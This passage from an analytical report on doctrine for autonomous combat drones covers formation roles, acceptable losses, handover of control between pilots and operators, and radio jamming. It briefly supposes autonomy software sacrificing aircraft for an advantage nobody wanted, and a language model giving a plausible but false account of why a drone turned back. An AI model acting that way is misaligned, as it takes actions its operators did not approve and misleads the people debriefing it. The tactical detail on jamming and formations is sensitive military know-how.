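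Suppose one missile carrier turned away from the enemy during Drawbridge. The record shows that its fuel was low, so the language model generates the explanation that the aircraft turned back to save fuel. The actual cause may have been an unusual radar signal that was absent from the learned software's training data. Both explanations fit the record, but the fuel explanation sounds more natural. If the squadron wrongly accepts it, engineers will adjust the fuel limit, and the carrier will turn away again the next time the signal appears.

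The squadron can test the explanation by replaying the flight in a simulator with full tanks. If the carrier still turns away, fuel was not the cause. The squadron can then remove the radar signal and run the flight again. This works only if the aircraft records enough to recreate the inputs its software received. Helfrich said his team was studying which commands and logic it could extract for debriefs. The Air Force has not published any test of whether a language model's explanations match the real causes. Until it does, doctrine should treat these explanations as suggestions and require a replay before anyone changes a tactic based on one.

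### When the software changes overnight

The Air Force can change a CCA's behaviour quickly because it buys mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. The software and aircraft fit together through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of technical standards that the government owns and any company can build to. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes moving software between types of aircraft in hours and sending new behaviours to the whole fleet at once. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's Hivemind software to Anduril's Lattice in flight.

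If an enemy introduces a new kind of jamming, engineers could correct the software on every aircraft within days. The Air Force can also replace a supplier whose software performs badly. Helfrich said the contracts pay companies to act on pilots' feedback, so he expects the software to keep changing after the aircraft enter service.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the separation allows rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". An aircraft that remains safe to fly after an update may still behave in ways the pilot doesn't expect. Brig. Gen. David Epperson told the AFA panel that the pilot's interface would stay the same across updates, so that an F-22 could use new capabilities immediately. Pilots wouldn't have to learn a new screen, but the familiar one could hide a change in how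 the aircraft carry out an order. The Drawbridge button would look the same if the carriers now flew twice as far apart, or if another company's software was interpreting the order.

When Penney asked how pilots would adapt to such changes, Epperson replied, "We're not there yet". He expected the Experimental Operations Unit to work it out as it wrote the TTPs. Doctrine could start with the principle that the amount of retraining should depend on how much the aircraft's behaviour has changed. The number of changed lines of code is a poor guide because a small edit can change a whole play.

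| Effect of the update | Example | Before the pilot's next mission |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change in behaviour | The aircraft starts up faster | Read a short notice |
| Different behaviour within a play's existing limits | Carriers fly further apart in Drawbridge | Practise the play in a simulator |
| New limits, a new play or a new supplier | Drawbridge now works with only two carriers | Qualify again on every affected play, including with faults |

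To sort updates this way, testers would run the old and new versions through the same simulated missions and give pilots a list of the differences. They would also need to restart the count of successful runs for any play that changed, because 300 good runs with the old version would be weak evidence about the new one.

The pilot should know which software version each aircraft is running, and the briefing should confirm it. All the aircraft in a play should normally run the same version, unless testers have shown that different versions work together. Squadrons need to keep the previous version ready in case the new one performs badly. Switching software in flight is useful in tests, but in combat it should happen only if the pilot has trained with both programs and agreed to the switch in the briefing.

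The main objection is that retraining delays updates, and quick updates are one of the best reasons to buy software this way. In a war, a commander might reasonably send pilots up with a correction they had never practised if the old version was getting aircraft shot down. Doctrine should allow this, but it should name the officer who can approve it and require the squadron to tell every pilot what has changed.

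## Roles, spacing and acceptable losses

A pilot with eight CCAs would keep most of them well ahead of the fighter, where they could find the enemy, launch the first missiles and draw fire away from people, and some would be lost. No major air force has published rules on where each aircraft should fly or which ones a pilot may sacrifice. The most detailed public ideas come from wargames, whose players decided what they wanted from the aircraft but did not have to direct them from a cockpit.

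### What each role gains and reveals

A missile carrier gives a formation more shots. *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes a hypothetical reusable CCA with six medium-range air-to-air missiles, the same number it assigns to the F-22. Adding four of these aircraft to one F-22 would raise the formation's total from six missiles to 30. The F-22 could also keep its radar off and its weapons bay shut, which is when a stealth fighter is hardest to detect. The carrier has to open its own bay to fire, which makes it easier to detect. Once its missiles are gone, it is useful mainly for drawing enemy fire.

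A forward sensor aircraft finds the enemy before the enemy can find the F-22. Its radar measures distance well but reveals the aircraft's position to anyone who detects the signal. An infrared sensor transmits nothing, but it gives only a direction and a rough distance. Two infrared sensors far apart can locate a target by crossing their bearings. Drawbridge, the invented play that sends one sensor aircraft towards each enemy group, loses this advantage unless both aircraft can still see both groups. A sensor aircraft with its radar off still has to send its findings back, and the enemy may detect that transmission.

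A jammer hides the other aircraft but exposes itself. Its strong transmissions let the enemy take a bearing on it, and some missiles home in on jamming. It should therefore keep its distance from the missile carriers. It should also start jamming late, because the first burst warns the enemy that there is something to hide.

The invented formation has no dedicated decoy, but any CCA can act as one because an enemy can't reliably tell what each aircraft carries. A decoy tempts the enemy to switch on radars and waste missiles. In the Mitchell Institute's 2023 wargame, one team planned to fly decoys in fours so that they looked like a formation of crewed fighters. The trick becomes less effective if pilots repeat it. If decoys always fly the same distance ahead of the real fighters, the enemy will eventually be able to use them to locate the fighters.

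### A looser formation

Brig. Gen. David Epperson told the AFA panel that he expected a "much more fluid environment", with several types of CCA on different tasks, some of them moving between controlling pilots during a mission. He said people first pictured a CCA as a "welded wingman", with one crewed aircraft and perhaps three CCAs flying in the old four-aircraft formation, and he warned testers against falling into that habit.

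This conflicts less than it seems with Penney's proposal to model CCAs on human formations. She was concerned mainly with how teammates communicate and support each other, and a CCA can report like a wingman from 60 kilometres away. The wargame players agreed with Epperson about distance. Even when they paired CCAs most closely with fighters, the two usually flew apart.

The old formation still has advantages. Its membership is fixed, so the pilot always knows which aircraft are in it, and every fighter pilot already understands it. In a looser group, the pilot has to keep track of which aircraft have joined, what they carry and how much fuel they have left. A sensible compromise would let aircraft join and leave only at places and times set in the briefing, except in an emergency. Each arriving aircraft would report its role, fuel, weapons and software version before the pilot accepted it.

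The players also wanted some CCAs to work with one another, not only to help crewed aircraft. Gunzinger and colleagues caution that this would take more capable software and equipment, which would raise the price.

### Positions in the invented mission

Suppose the two enemy groups approach the radar plane from 45 degrees either side of a centre line. After the pilot orders Drawbridge, the formation could look like this. All the distances are illustrative.

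| Aircraft | Distance from the radar plane | Distance from the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| F-22, on the centre line | 40 km | – |
| Jammers, one on each side | 60 km | 42 km |
| Missile carriers, split between the sides | 80 km | 59 km |
| Sensor aircraft, one on each side | 100 km | 77 km |

The F-22 has to stay near the middle to keep direct radio contact with all the CCAs on both sides. Some of the wargame players thought that reliable direct links of 50 miles, or about 80 kilometres, would be enough for most CCAs. Every aircraft in the table is within that distance of the F-22, but CCAs on opposite sides are all farther apart than that. If the pilot flew out to join the carriers on one side, the carriers on the other would be 113 kilometres away and out of reach. The players' remedy was to give one or two aircraft in each group a longer-range radio.

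The pilot also has little time. Suppose the radar plane reports both groups 330 kilometres away, flying towards it at 300 metres a second. They will reach Drawbridge's 150-kilometre line in ten minutes. If the carriers' missiles average 1,000 metres a second, the carriers have to fire about 70 seconds before the groups reach the line. The carriers need about four minutes to get from a patrol position on the centre line to their blocking positions, so the pilot has less than five minutes to understand the situation and give the order. The sensor aircraft would need more than five minutes for the same move, so they should patrol out on the two sides from the start.

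The sensor aircraft should search with infrared first and use radar only if infrared can't locate the target precisely enough. The jammers should start shortly before the carriers fire. The F-22 should fire last, if at all, because a shot would expose the only person in the formation.

Real distances could be much longer. China has built long-range missiles to attack radar planes, and the wargame players expected to keep theirs 600 to 800 nautical miles (1,100 to 1,500 kilometres) from the Taiwan Strait. A wider safety zone would stretch the formation and its radio links.

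### Keeping the aircraft apart

Aircraft in large groups avoid one another partly by using altitude blocks, bands of height that are each assigned to one aircraft or group. Blocks don't depend on radio, so they still work under jamming. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen of the Experimental Operations Unit gave the AFA panel the example of a strike package, a force assembled for one attack, with 150 aircraft. Everyone in it would have to trust the CCAs to stay in their block, and most of the pilots would have no tablet showing what the CCAs were about to do. In training, a CCA flying home must not enter someone else's block.

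There aren't enough altitude blocks to give every aircraft its own. Between 20,000 and 50,000 feet there are 30 blocks of 1,000 feet, or one for every five aircraft in Jensen's package, so planners also have to separate aircraft by area and time. The invented formation could use four blocks, one for the F-22 and one each for the carriers, sensor aircraft and jammers. Software would then have to separate the CCAs within each block. The formation flight that Stassis reported in November 2026 was a first step towards that.

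Altitude blocks no longer keep aircraft apart when one has to leave its block suddenly. An F-22 pilot evading a missile may dive through several, and at 50 metres a second an aircraft drops 1,000 feet in about six seconds. The CCAs should move out of the fighter's way, but they need its position to do so. Sharing positions by radio works until the enemy jams it. Onboard sensors don't depend on the radio link, but a CCA that first detects another jet five kilometres away, closing at 600 metres a second, has just over eight seconds to react.

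Keeping drones from hitting the crewed aircraft they fly with has proved hard even without an enemy. In 2025 Col. Derek Brannon, who led the Marine Corps office that plans future aviation, said the service still had "a lot to learn" about flying a drone next to an F-35 "and not hitting each other". TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don't Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* adds that existing systems for detecting and avoiding other aircraft are designed largely for controlled airspace. It also notes that when the X-62A, a test jet flown by AI, fought a mock dogfight with a crewed F-16, the two aircraft were exchanging data throughout. An enemy aircraft would not share its data, and a friendly one might be unable to.

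By April 2026 the Marines were reporting good progress towards fielding drones with their F-35s, according to TWZ's *F-35s Quarterbacking Drones Seen As Gateway To USMC's 6th Gen Fighter* (2026). D'Urso (2026) describes the FQ-42's flight with two crewed fighters that September as preparation for crewed aircraft to control the drones. These were small formations in planned tests, so they are weak evidence about a package of 150.

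In the invented mission, the nearest CCA is normally more than 40 kilometres from the F-22. The risk of collision is highest when aircraft join, leave or return to base, and aircraft in a looser formation do all three more often. Doctrine should require a reserved altitude and route for each of these movements, especially for the silent missile carrier, because it can't tell anyone where it is going.

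### What the wargames found

In the July 2023 game, three teams of Air Force and industry specialists planned air operations for a war over Taiwan in 2030. One team had to clear a path through Chinese fighters and radar planes, another had to protect American radar planes and tankers, and the third had to attack the air defences of Chinese warships. They chose from ten hypothetical CCA designs in three price bands. Expendable aircraft cost $2 million to $15 million each, reusable aircraft whose loss a commander could accept cost $15 million to $40 million, and the rest cost more.

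All three teams sent CCAs in first to confuse and exhaust the Chinese defences, then sent crewed fighters in large numbers. For the first two days they asked for 562 CCAs in total, including 402 of a single expendable type about the size of a cruise missile, with two air-to-air missiles and no landing gear. For the next two weeks they asked for more of the reusable types. Nobody chose the two supersonic designs, which could manoeuvre like fighters, although CSIS lists dogfighting among the jobs that Air Force leaders have in mind for CCAs. At that price, the players would rather have bought more F-35s.

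The teams used far fewer than eight CCAs per fighter when the two attacked together. The first team's second wave paired four F-22s with eight CCAs and eight F-35s with 16, or two per fighter. The team assigned to protect radar planes, the job closest to the invented mission, asked for roughly three CCAs per fighter across its opening force. The first team's opening wave had many more CCAs than fighters, but it relied on radar planes and relay drones for command.

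*Rebuilding America's Air Force* (Gunzinger and Penney, 2026) describes a second game, held in June 2025, that compared two versions of the Air Force in 2035. Both teams had about the same number of fighters, but one had more of the newest aircraft. That team would probably have stopped a Chinese landing "by the thinnest of margins", while the other failed. Both used CCAs to keep up the pressure between crewed attacks, and players often called them "missile sponges". Players were hopeful about the mission autonomy but doubted that it would be reliable enough. They were more confident giving CCAs simple tasks that supported the main attacks without being part of them. Their doubts are a reason for caution about the invented mission, in which the CCAs are the main defence.

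The Mitchell Institute has a stake in the subject. It has defence companies as sponsors and is part of the Air & Space Forces Association, which promotes American air power. Executives from Kratos and General Atomics, two makers of such drones, spoke at the launch of the 2024 report, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Research Report Release* (2024). The 2026 report calls for at least $45 billion a year in extra funding for the Department of the Air Force. None of this makes the findings wrong, and the players' doubts about autonomy and expensive CCAs hardly read like advertising. But the series started from the premise that CCA requirements needed refining and ways to use the aircraft needed developing, according to a Mitchell Institute (2024) briefing, so the games were a poor test of whether the money would be better spent on something else.

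The design of the games matters more. The CCAs were hypothetical, and the 2023 players chose from designs that specialists had developed at a game the year before. In 2025 the organisers barred the American teams from using the other services or allied forces, partly to save time. The players acted as campaign planners and moved aircraft by the dozen, so nobody had to direct two CCAs, let alone eight, while flying a fighter. They chose ratios based on what they thought a force needed, which may be more CCAs than one pilot can handle.

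The Air Force runs its own wargames but publishes little about them. More than 150 people took part in a two-week wargame in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026). The U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board has studied how CCAs should work with piloted aircraft and how to divide tasks between the pilot and AI. Its public abstract, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Next Generation Air Dominance*, lists two offices to contact for the recommendations.

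### When to accept a loss

A commander could decide which risks are worth taking with an expected-value rule, which weighs each outcome by its probability. The rule would allow a pilot to risk a CCA when:

fall in the chance of mission failure × value of the mission > rise in the chance of losing the CCA × cost of losing it

Suppose the commander values the radar plane at $1 billion, which covers the aircraft and the warning it provides but not its crew. Sending a CCA forward to draw fire raises the CCA's chance of being shot down from 10% to 60%. The table shows how much safer the radar plane would have to become to justify the added risk. The figures are invented, though the first two prices fall within the wargame's bands.

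| CCA at risk | Cost of losing it | Reduction needed in the chance of losing the radar plane |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap decoy | $10 million | 0.5 percentage points |
| Missile carrier, easily replaced | $25 million | 1.25 percentage points |
| Missile carrier, no replacement for weeks | $100 million | 5 percentage points |
| Last working sensor aircraft | $200 million | 10 percentage points |

An aircraft's scarcity can matter more than its price. The two missile carriers are identical, but losing the second is four times as serious because the squadron will have to fight without it. An aircraft's remaining capability also matters. A carrier that has fired all its missiles is a better decoy than a full one, so the pilot should normally send the empty one.

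In the middle of a fight, nobody can estimate a change of one percentage point. The calculation belongs on the ground, where the commander can turn it into simple limits for the pilot. In the invented mission, the pilot might be allowed to lose two missile carriers and one jammer, but never both sensor aircraft. The pilot decides when to accept these losses and may exceed the limit to save a crewed aircraft.

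The software may suggest a sacrifice but shouldn't choose one unless the pilot has ordered a play that includes it. Otherwise the pilot could discover too late that the software had sacrificed aircraft for an advantage nobody wanted, much as the swarm in Penney's example accepted losses at its edges. One wargame team was also prepared to crash CCAs that had run out of missiles or lacked the fuel to get home into targets. Crashing an aircraft into a target is an attack and needs the same approval as firing a missile.

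The main objection to treating these aircraft as expendable is that they cost tens of millions of dollars each. Eight at $25 million each cost $200 million, and an air-to-air missile that destroys one costs far less than the aircraft. The House Armed Services Committee seems to share this concern. In May 2026 it wrote that the country needed CCAs able to fly varied missions over long ranges "all while minimizing attrition", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

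Commanders already risk crewed aircraft that cost more than a CCA. Losing a CCA is a good trade if the missile that destroys it would otherwise have hit an F-22 or the radar plane. It can also be worthwhile if the enemy is short of missiles, as a warship may be, because it has to return to port to reload its air defences.

Both sides have a point, but the objection is stronger against routine sacrifice. The wargame players hesitated to risk CCAs that they considered too sophisticated, and in 2025 they stressed that they were willing to lose the aircraft only because of the low price. The FQ-42 and FQ-44 take off from runways and fly again, so they resemble the game's reusable designs much more than the small expendable type that made up most of the first two days' requests. A commander should be willing to risk them for something valuable but shouldn't plan to use them up to absorb enemy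 missiles, a job that needs a cheaper aircraft.

A squadron can run out of CCAs even if each mission achieves enough to justify its losses. If it starts with 24, sends eight on each mission and loses two each time, it will have six left after nine missions. In the 2025 game, losses of CCAs and other aircraft lengthened the gaps between the American attacks and left fewer CCAs to fill them. Besides the limit on losses in a single mission, the squadron therefore needs a limit for the week or the campaign, set by someone who can see how many aircraft are left.

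## Who controls each aircraft and how control passes

The US Air Force plans to keep CCAs in their own squadrons and lend them to whichever fighters need them, so several people will hold some authority over each CCA during a flight. The pilot directing the CCAs is seldom the person who can see how many are left. No air force has published a procedure for passing a CCA from one controller to another in combat.

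### Command, tactical control and custody

Command is lasting authority over a unit. The commander of a CCA squadron is responsible for its aircraft, people and maintenance whether or not any of the aircraft are flying. Tactical control is authority limited to an assigned task. The air component commander normally exercises it through an air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and runs the air campaign. Custody, as used here, is the right to give one aircraft an order at a given moment.

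The F-22 pilot in the invented mission needs only custody. The table shows one workable division.

| Holder | Command | Tactical control | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA squadron | Yes | In training at home | During take-off and landing |
| Air operations centre | No | Yes, for the air component commander | Only when nobody closer can take it |
| Radar plane | No | If the commander delegates it for an area | Between fighters, or when a pilot needs relief |
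| Controlling pilot | No | No | For most of the fight |

Rules for the two kinds of authority would probably go in different publications. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-0.1, Command and Control* now concentrates on distributed control and states that the service has moved command relationships into its general volume on operations.

Two people can also share control of one aircraft. NATO's standard for drone control stations, ratified in 2002, defines five levels of access, according to Defense Update's *STANAG 4586*. They range from receiving a drone's data second-hand to controlling the whole flight, including take-off and landing. A person at one of the middle levels can point the camera but can't steer the aircraft.

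Australia has tried a split of this kind with a live missile. Boeing (2025) describes a test in which an MQ-28, an E-7A radar plane and an F/A-18F fighter took off from separate places. An operator aboard the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28. The F/A-18F flew in formation with the MQ-28 and tracked the target drone, and the E-7A crew authorised the shot that destroyed it. Six months earlier, one E-7A operator had controlled two MQ-28s in flight and a third, digital one (Boeing, 2025).

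These tests are good evidence that a radar plane can hold custody while a fighter works alongside the CCA. But they covered a planned engagement with one target, and Boeing does not explain what would have happened if the fighter crew had urgently needed the MQ-28 elsewhere.

### Squadrons without pilots

In October 2025 Gen. Ken Wilsbach, then the nominee for Air Force chief of staff, told senators that CCAs would form their own squadrons and disperse to fly with crewed jets. *US Air Force drone wingmen to get own squadrons, chief nominee says* (Losey, 2025) reports that Wilsbach saw no reason to exclude the Air National Guard or the Reserve. Four months later, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen told the AFA panel that the units would be called "autonomous fighter squadrons". His team was still working out which kinds of specialists they needed.

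Separate squadrons let the Air Force base CCAs wherever best suits their range and runway needs, and send them to the part of the campaign that is short of aircraft. The drawback is that an F-22 pilot may first meet the eight CCAs in the air, an hour after take-off. Brig. Gen. David Epperson pointed out that crewed flights from different bases already meet this way. But those crews can talk to each other, whereas a CCA has only the information somebody has loaded into it. Jensen considered it a failure if the CCAs did not have the mission's requirements and limits by the time they joined the crewed aircraft.

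Jensen also expected each CCA to have "potentially dozens of different people interacting with the system" in a day. Some of them will be on the ground. The Air Force is developing a portable ground station, the Command and Control Enclave, so that "the right operator, with the right permissions" can operate a CCA, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Tests Ground Stations for Commanding CCAs, Eyes Contract Next Summer*. Five companies brought prototypes to an airfield in Ohio, where evaluators measured how long each took to start, connect and send a command. Anduril's own system, which consists of two portable cases and a laptop, has already loaded mission plans into a YFQ-44A, started its taxi and take-off, and given it tasks in flight.

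The chosen system will go first to the Experimental Operations Unit, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF Completes Key Prototype Evaluations for Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. The unit will then have at least two ways to direct a CCA in flight, a fighter's tablet and a ground station, and will need a rule for which one controls the aircraft.

### Cockpit or command centre

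CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center*, by a researcher and three serving colonels, is the fullest public treatment of who should direct CCAs. Its argument rests on a trade-off between what it calls tactical responsiveness and operational effectiveness. A pilot on the scene can redirect CCAs within seconds of a surprise, while staff at a command centre can see the whole campaign and concentrate aircraft where they matter most.

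CSIS works through the trade-off in a fictional war. A coalition has fought for thirty days to stop an authoritarian state from annexing a neighbour's territory. Neither side controls the air, and the front line is static. The coalition's planners weigh three campaigns. They could win control of the air before attacking on the ground (counterair), hit supplies and transport behind the front while ground forces attack (interdiction), or concentrate aircraft on the front line to help troops break through (close air support).

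| Campaign | Task | Who should direct the CCAs | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterair | Hunting enemy fighters, attacking air defences | Flight leader | The enemy's reaction changes the task |
| Counterair | Defending against aircraft and missiles | Air defence commander, on the ground or in a radar plane | Aircraft must work with ships and ground-based missiles |
| Interdiction | Planned attacks on supplies | Command centre | Targets and timing depend on the wider plan |
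| Interdiction | Searching an area for moving targets | Flight leader | Nobody knows beforehand where the targets are |
| Close air support | Attacks near friendly troops | Controller with the troops | That person can follow the ground battle |

In one example, two F-35s with four CCAs each meet more enemy fighters than their pilots expected. The flight leader orders the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy while the F-35s pull back. A distant headquarters would struggle to give that order in time. In another example, a command centre sends CCAs to escort cruise missiles fired by an army battery and a destroyer, without needing to involve a fighter pilot.

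Under this scheme, the F-22 pilot in the invented mission would not be in charge, because protecting a radar plane is a defensive task. That seems wrong when the pilot has less than five minutes to order the defence and the enemy is jamming the radios. CSIS has in mind missile batteries and warships defending a large area, but eight CCAs around a single aircraft are more like the F-35s and their eight CCAs. Who controls the aircraft should depend more on how quickly the task will change and who can still contact them than on the name of the mission.

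CSIS also describes a case that crosses its categories. A squadron of F-35s is hunting enemy fighters with its CCAs. The command post learns that a squadron of advanced enemy fighters is heading for a "high-value air asset", such as a radar plane or tanker, hundreds of miles away. The command post takes the CCAs from the F-35s and sends the CCAs to help defend it, while the F-35s continue their mission at greater risk.

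The CCAs may not reach the radar plane in time. Suppose they are 500 kilometres away and fly at 250 metres a second, so they need 33 minutes to reach it. Enemy fighters that also start 500 kilometres away, fly at 300 metres a second and can fire from 200 kilometres would be in range in 17 minutes. The radar plane could extend that to 50 minutes by turning away at 200 metres a second, but the CCAs would then have to catch up with it, unless it fled towards them. Keeping a few CCAs in reserve near the radar plane would be more dependable.

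The command post might also take back the CCAs without knowing that the F-35 pilots had just sent them forward to draw fire. A sensible rule would let the command post reclaim CCAs immediately if they are not yet fighting. If they are, the pilot would have a minute to release them or explain the delay, and the command post could then insist on their release.

Even on a mission where CSIS would put the pilot in control, someone else must therefore be able to take the CCAs away from the pilot. The two kinds of authority are compatible if the command centre uses tactical control to decide which fighter gets the CCAs and the pilot uses custody to decide what they do.

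Jamming may cut off the command centre just when aircraft need to move between pilots. Mitchell Institute (2023) presents distributed control as the remedy. The commander could authorise an officer aboard the radar plane to reassign CCAs within one area. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) distinguishes sharing information closely from making decisions depend on one another. Every controller in the area should be able to see who has custody of each CCA, but a routine handover shouldn't need approval from headquarters.

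CSIS reasoned from hypothetical campaigns and did not test its scheme with wargame players or pilots. One of its examples assigns ten CCAs to a single fighter, more than even Lockheed Martin claims a pilot can direct. CSIS recommends wargames and trials of cockpit controls under stress.

### A handover, step by step

The procedure below is a proposal. In the invented mission, the F-22 pilot is getting too busy and wants an operator aboard the radar plane to take control of the two jammers.

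| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The pilot offers the jammers to the operator | The operator doesn't notice |
| Authentication | Each jammer checks a digital key to confirm who the operator is | An enemy imitates a controller, or an expired key shuts out a friendly one |
| Transfer | Each jammer sends the operator its current task, fuel, faults, software version and any weapons limits | The operator inherits a task without knowing its purpose |
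| Acceptance | The operator takes the jammers or refuses them | A busy operator accepts out of habit |
| Lock-out | Each jammer stops obeying the pilot and tells both people | The message never reaches the pilot |

The pilot keeps control of the jammers until the last step of a handover, so one that stalls halfway leaves them with the pilot. The aircraft should send its own task and limits, because the pilot and the operator may be looking at different versions. The operator must also be free to refuse, because a handover to someone already at the limit for that phase of the fight would only move the overload from one person to another.

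Without a reliable lock-out, the pilot and the operator may both believe they have control. Suppose the pilot sends a missile carrier to the left of the radar plane, and 20 seconds later the operator sends it to the right. Both receive an acknowledgement and think their side is covered, but the carrier obeys the later order and leaves the left side open.

The opposite mistake, leaving an aircraft with no controller, is harder to notice. If the pilot thinks the operator has taken control of a jamming aircraft, and the operator thinks the pilot still has it, neither watches it. At 250 metres a second it flies 30 kilometres in two minutes, and it may still be jamming a frequency that friendly aircraft now need.

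Engineers can prevent an aircraft from obeying two people at once by numbering each period of control. If the pilot holds number 7 and the operator takes over with number 8, the aircraft rejects any order marked 7 that arrives afterward, even one delayed by jamming. Some databases use the same method to stop an old controller from overwriting a new one's work.

Numbering can't guarantee that both people know who has control, because the lock-out message may get lost, and so may any reply confirming that it arrived. This is the two generals problem in computer science, and it has been proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. The pilot's screen should mark a handover as unconfirmed until the aircraft reports its new controller. Until then, the pilot should keep watching the aircraft and check who controls it before sending another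 order.

Frequent handovers make even rare mistakes matter. If eight CCAs each change hands six times during a mission, there are 48 handovers. If one handover in 100 leaves somebody with a false belief, and the mistakes are independent, about 38% of missions will include at least one mistake. Handing over aircraft in groups would reduce the number of handovers, as would planning most of them for quiet periods.

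### When the pilot can't continue

A pilot can predict when fuel will run low, so the briefing can set a time and place for the handover. The relief pilot should arrive early enough to finish it before the first pilot has to leave. The CCAs may also be short of fuel, so the relief pilot should refuse any that can't stay long enough to be useful.

Overload gives much less warning, and an overloaded pilot has little time for a five-step procedure. It would help to have a standby controller who already receives the CCAs' data and has passed the authentication check. The pilot could then offer control of a whole group with one button, and the standby controller would only have to accept.

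The radar plane is a good place for that person. Under the earlier figures for an approaching enemy, an operator who could give the CCAs 70% of the available attention could direct eight of them, compared with three for the pilot.

If the enemy shoots down the F-22, nobody is left to make the request or confirm the lock-out. Each CCA therefore needs a list of successors before take-off. The invented mission has no second fighter, so the radar plane's operator would be first on the list, followed by a ground station.

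With the 80-kilometre radio links assumed earlier, the radar plane could reach the jammers, but the missile carriers would be at the limit of its range and the sensor aircraft beyond it. If the radar plane took control, it could reach the whole formation only if the carriers relayed its orders. Planners should check the successor's radio links as well as the pilot's.

A CCA also can't distinguish a dead pilot from a jammed radio. If it seeks a new controller after ten seconds of silence, short bursts of jamming will cause needless changes of control. If it waits a minute, the enemy fighters come much nearer while nobody directs it. Numbered custody makes a shorter wait safer, because the aircraft rejects conflicting orders from the original pilot if that pilot's radio recovers. It then reports who is in charge, and the pilot can ask for control back.

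Jamming may also split the formation, so that the pilot can reach only four CCAs and the operator takes the other four. Each aircraft would still have one controller, but a play that needs all eight would no longer work. The pilot and the operator should each start a version of the play that their own four aircraft can fly. A CCA that cannot reach anyone on its list has to follow its lost-link instructions.

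### Other services and allies

Other services could eventually control the aircraft too. In 2023 Rear Adm. Andrew Loiselle, the Navy's director of air warfare, said he was "very close" to a signed agreement under which the Navy and Air Force could control each other's CCAs. TWZ's *Navy Carrier-Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled* gives the example of a B-21 bomber that collects CCAs launched from an aircraft carrier, takes them into defended airspace and returns them to the Navy on the way out. If the enemy destroyed one control station, another service's ship, aircraft or ground station could take over. But more people would hold valid keys, which would give an enemy more chances to steal one.

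The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps have since agreed on common standards for command and control, communications and autonomy, according to Aviation Week's *How the U.S. Services Are Teaming For Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. In December 2026, Trevithick still described seamless exchange of control as a goal.

Allies are also working on sharing control of aircraft. *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S* (Trimble, 2026) reports that American and Australian pilots will be technically able to take turns controlling the same MQ-28, because the US Air Force shared its interface standards with Australia. Glenn Ferguson, who runs the MQ-28 programme at Boeing, said, "Your CCA is my CCA." Ferguson is selling the aircraft, but Boeing did use the standards in the missile test. The Netherlands has also agreed to acquire prototype CCAs and work with the Americans on shared autonomy,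 according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development*.

Common software lets an American pilot take control of an Australian aircraft, but it doesn't determine what the pilot is allowed to do with the aircraft. Countries in a coalition normally keep full command of their own forces and give allies only narrower authority over them. Australia might lend an MQ-28 for a patrol but forbid it to cross a certain border. That limit should stay in force through every handover, and the borrowing pilot shouldn't be able to remove it. If the pilot's own orders are stricter, those should apply too.

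The owner's limit on losses should be passed on in the same way. A Navy pilot who borrows four Air Force CCAs for an hour has every reason to risk them freely, but the lending squadron has to fly the next day's missions with whatever comes back.

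## What the aircraft do when communications fail

A CCA that can't reach any controller has only the instructions it received before the link failed. The pilot needs to know those instructions too, because inferring the aircraft's behavior from them may be the only way to find it. No major air force has published such instructions for CCAs, although communications will certainly fail at times. Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took such failures "as a given", as quoted in *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023).

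### How jamming breaks a link

A jammer transmits noise on a radio's frequency. The noise has to reach the receiver, so an enemy who wants to block the F-22 pilot's orders must jam the CCA rather than the F-22. This is easier when the CCA flies ahead of the fighter, because it is closer to the enemy.

Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a transmitter twice as far away delivers a quarter of the strength. For an order from the F-22 to a CCA, with both distances measured from the CCA:

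jamming / signal = (jammer's power / F-22 radio's power) × (distance to F-22 / distance to jammer)²

L3Harris' *BANSHEE Advanced Tactical Data Link (ATDL) Transceiver* (2025) lists a power of 1 watt for a small radio in the BANSHEE family. Radios from the same family provided the data link for the F-22 test in October 2025, but they may have been more powerful. In the Drawbridge formation, the F-22 is 59 kilometres from each missile carrier. If an enemy jammer 200 kilometres from one carrier directs the equivalent of 10,000 watts at it, the jamming that reaches the carrier is 10,000 × (59 / 200)², or about 870, times as strong as an order the pilot sends at 1 watt.

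The order can still get through if the radio slows down. *NCW 101* (2010), a primer on military networks, gives a rough rule that making a link ten times more resistant to jamming cuts its data rate by nine-tenths. The L3Harris radio can slow from 11 million bits a second to 4,000, a factor of 2,750. If the radio can withstand jamming as strong as the signal when running at full speed, it would have to slow to about 12,600 bits a second in this example. At that rate, a 500-bit order would take a twenty-fifth of a second to send, but a one-megabyte image would take more than ten minutes, so the pilot could order Drawbridge without being able to see the view from the carrier.

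The table repeats the calculation for other distances. The last column shows how close the jammer can come to the carrier before even the slowest rate fails.

| Distance from F-22 to carrier | Jamming relative to signal, jammer at 200 km | Link fails when the jammer is within |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 225 times | 57 km |
| 59 km | 870 times | 113 km |
| 113 km | 3,190 times | 215 km |
| 400 km | 40,000 times | 763 km |

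A link can also fail in only one direction. When the jammer is 113 kilometres from the carrier, it is still about 167 kilometres from the F-22, so the carrier's reports get through after the pilot's orders have stopped arriving. The pilot sees a live symbol and may assume that the carrier is still receiving orders. Each CCA should therefore report how long it has gone without receiving anything.

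### The links and their limits

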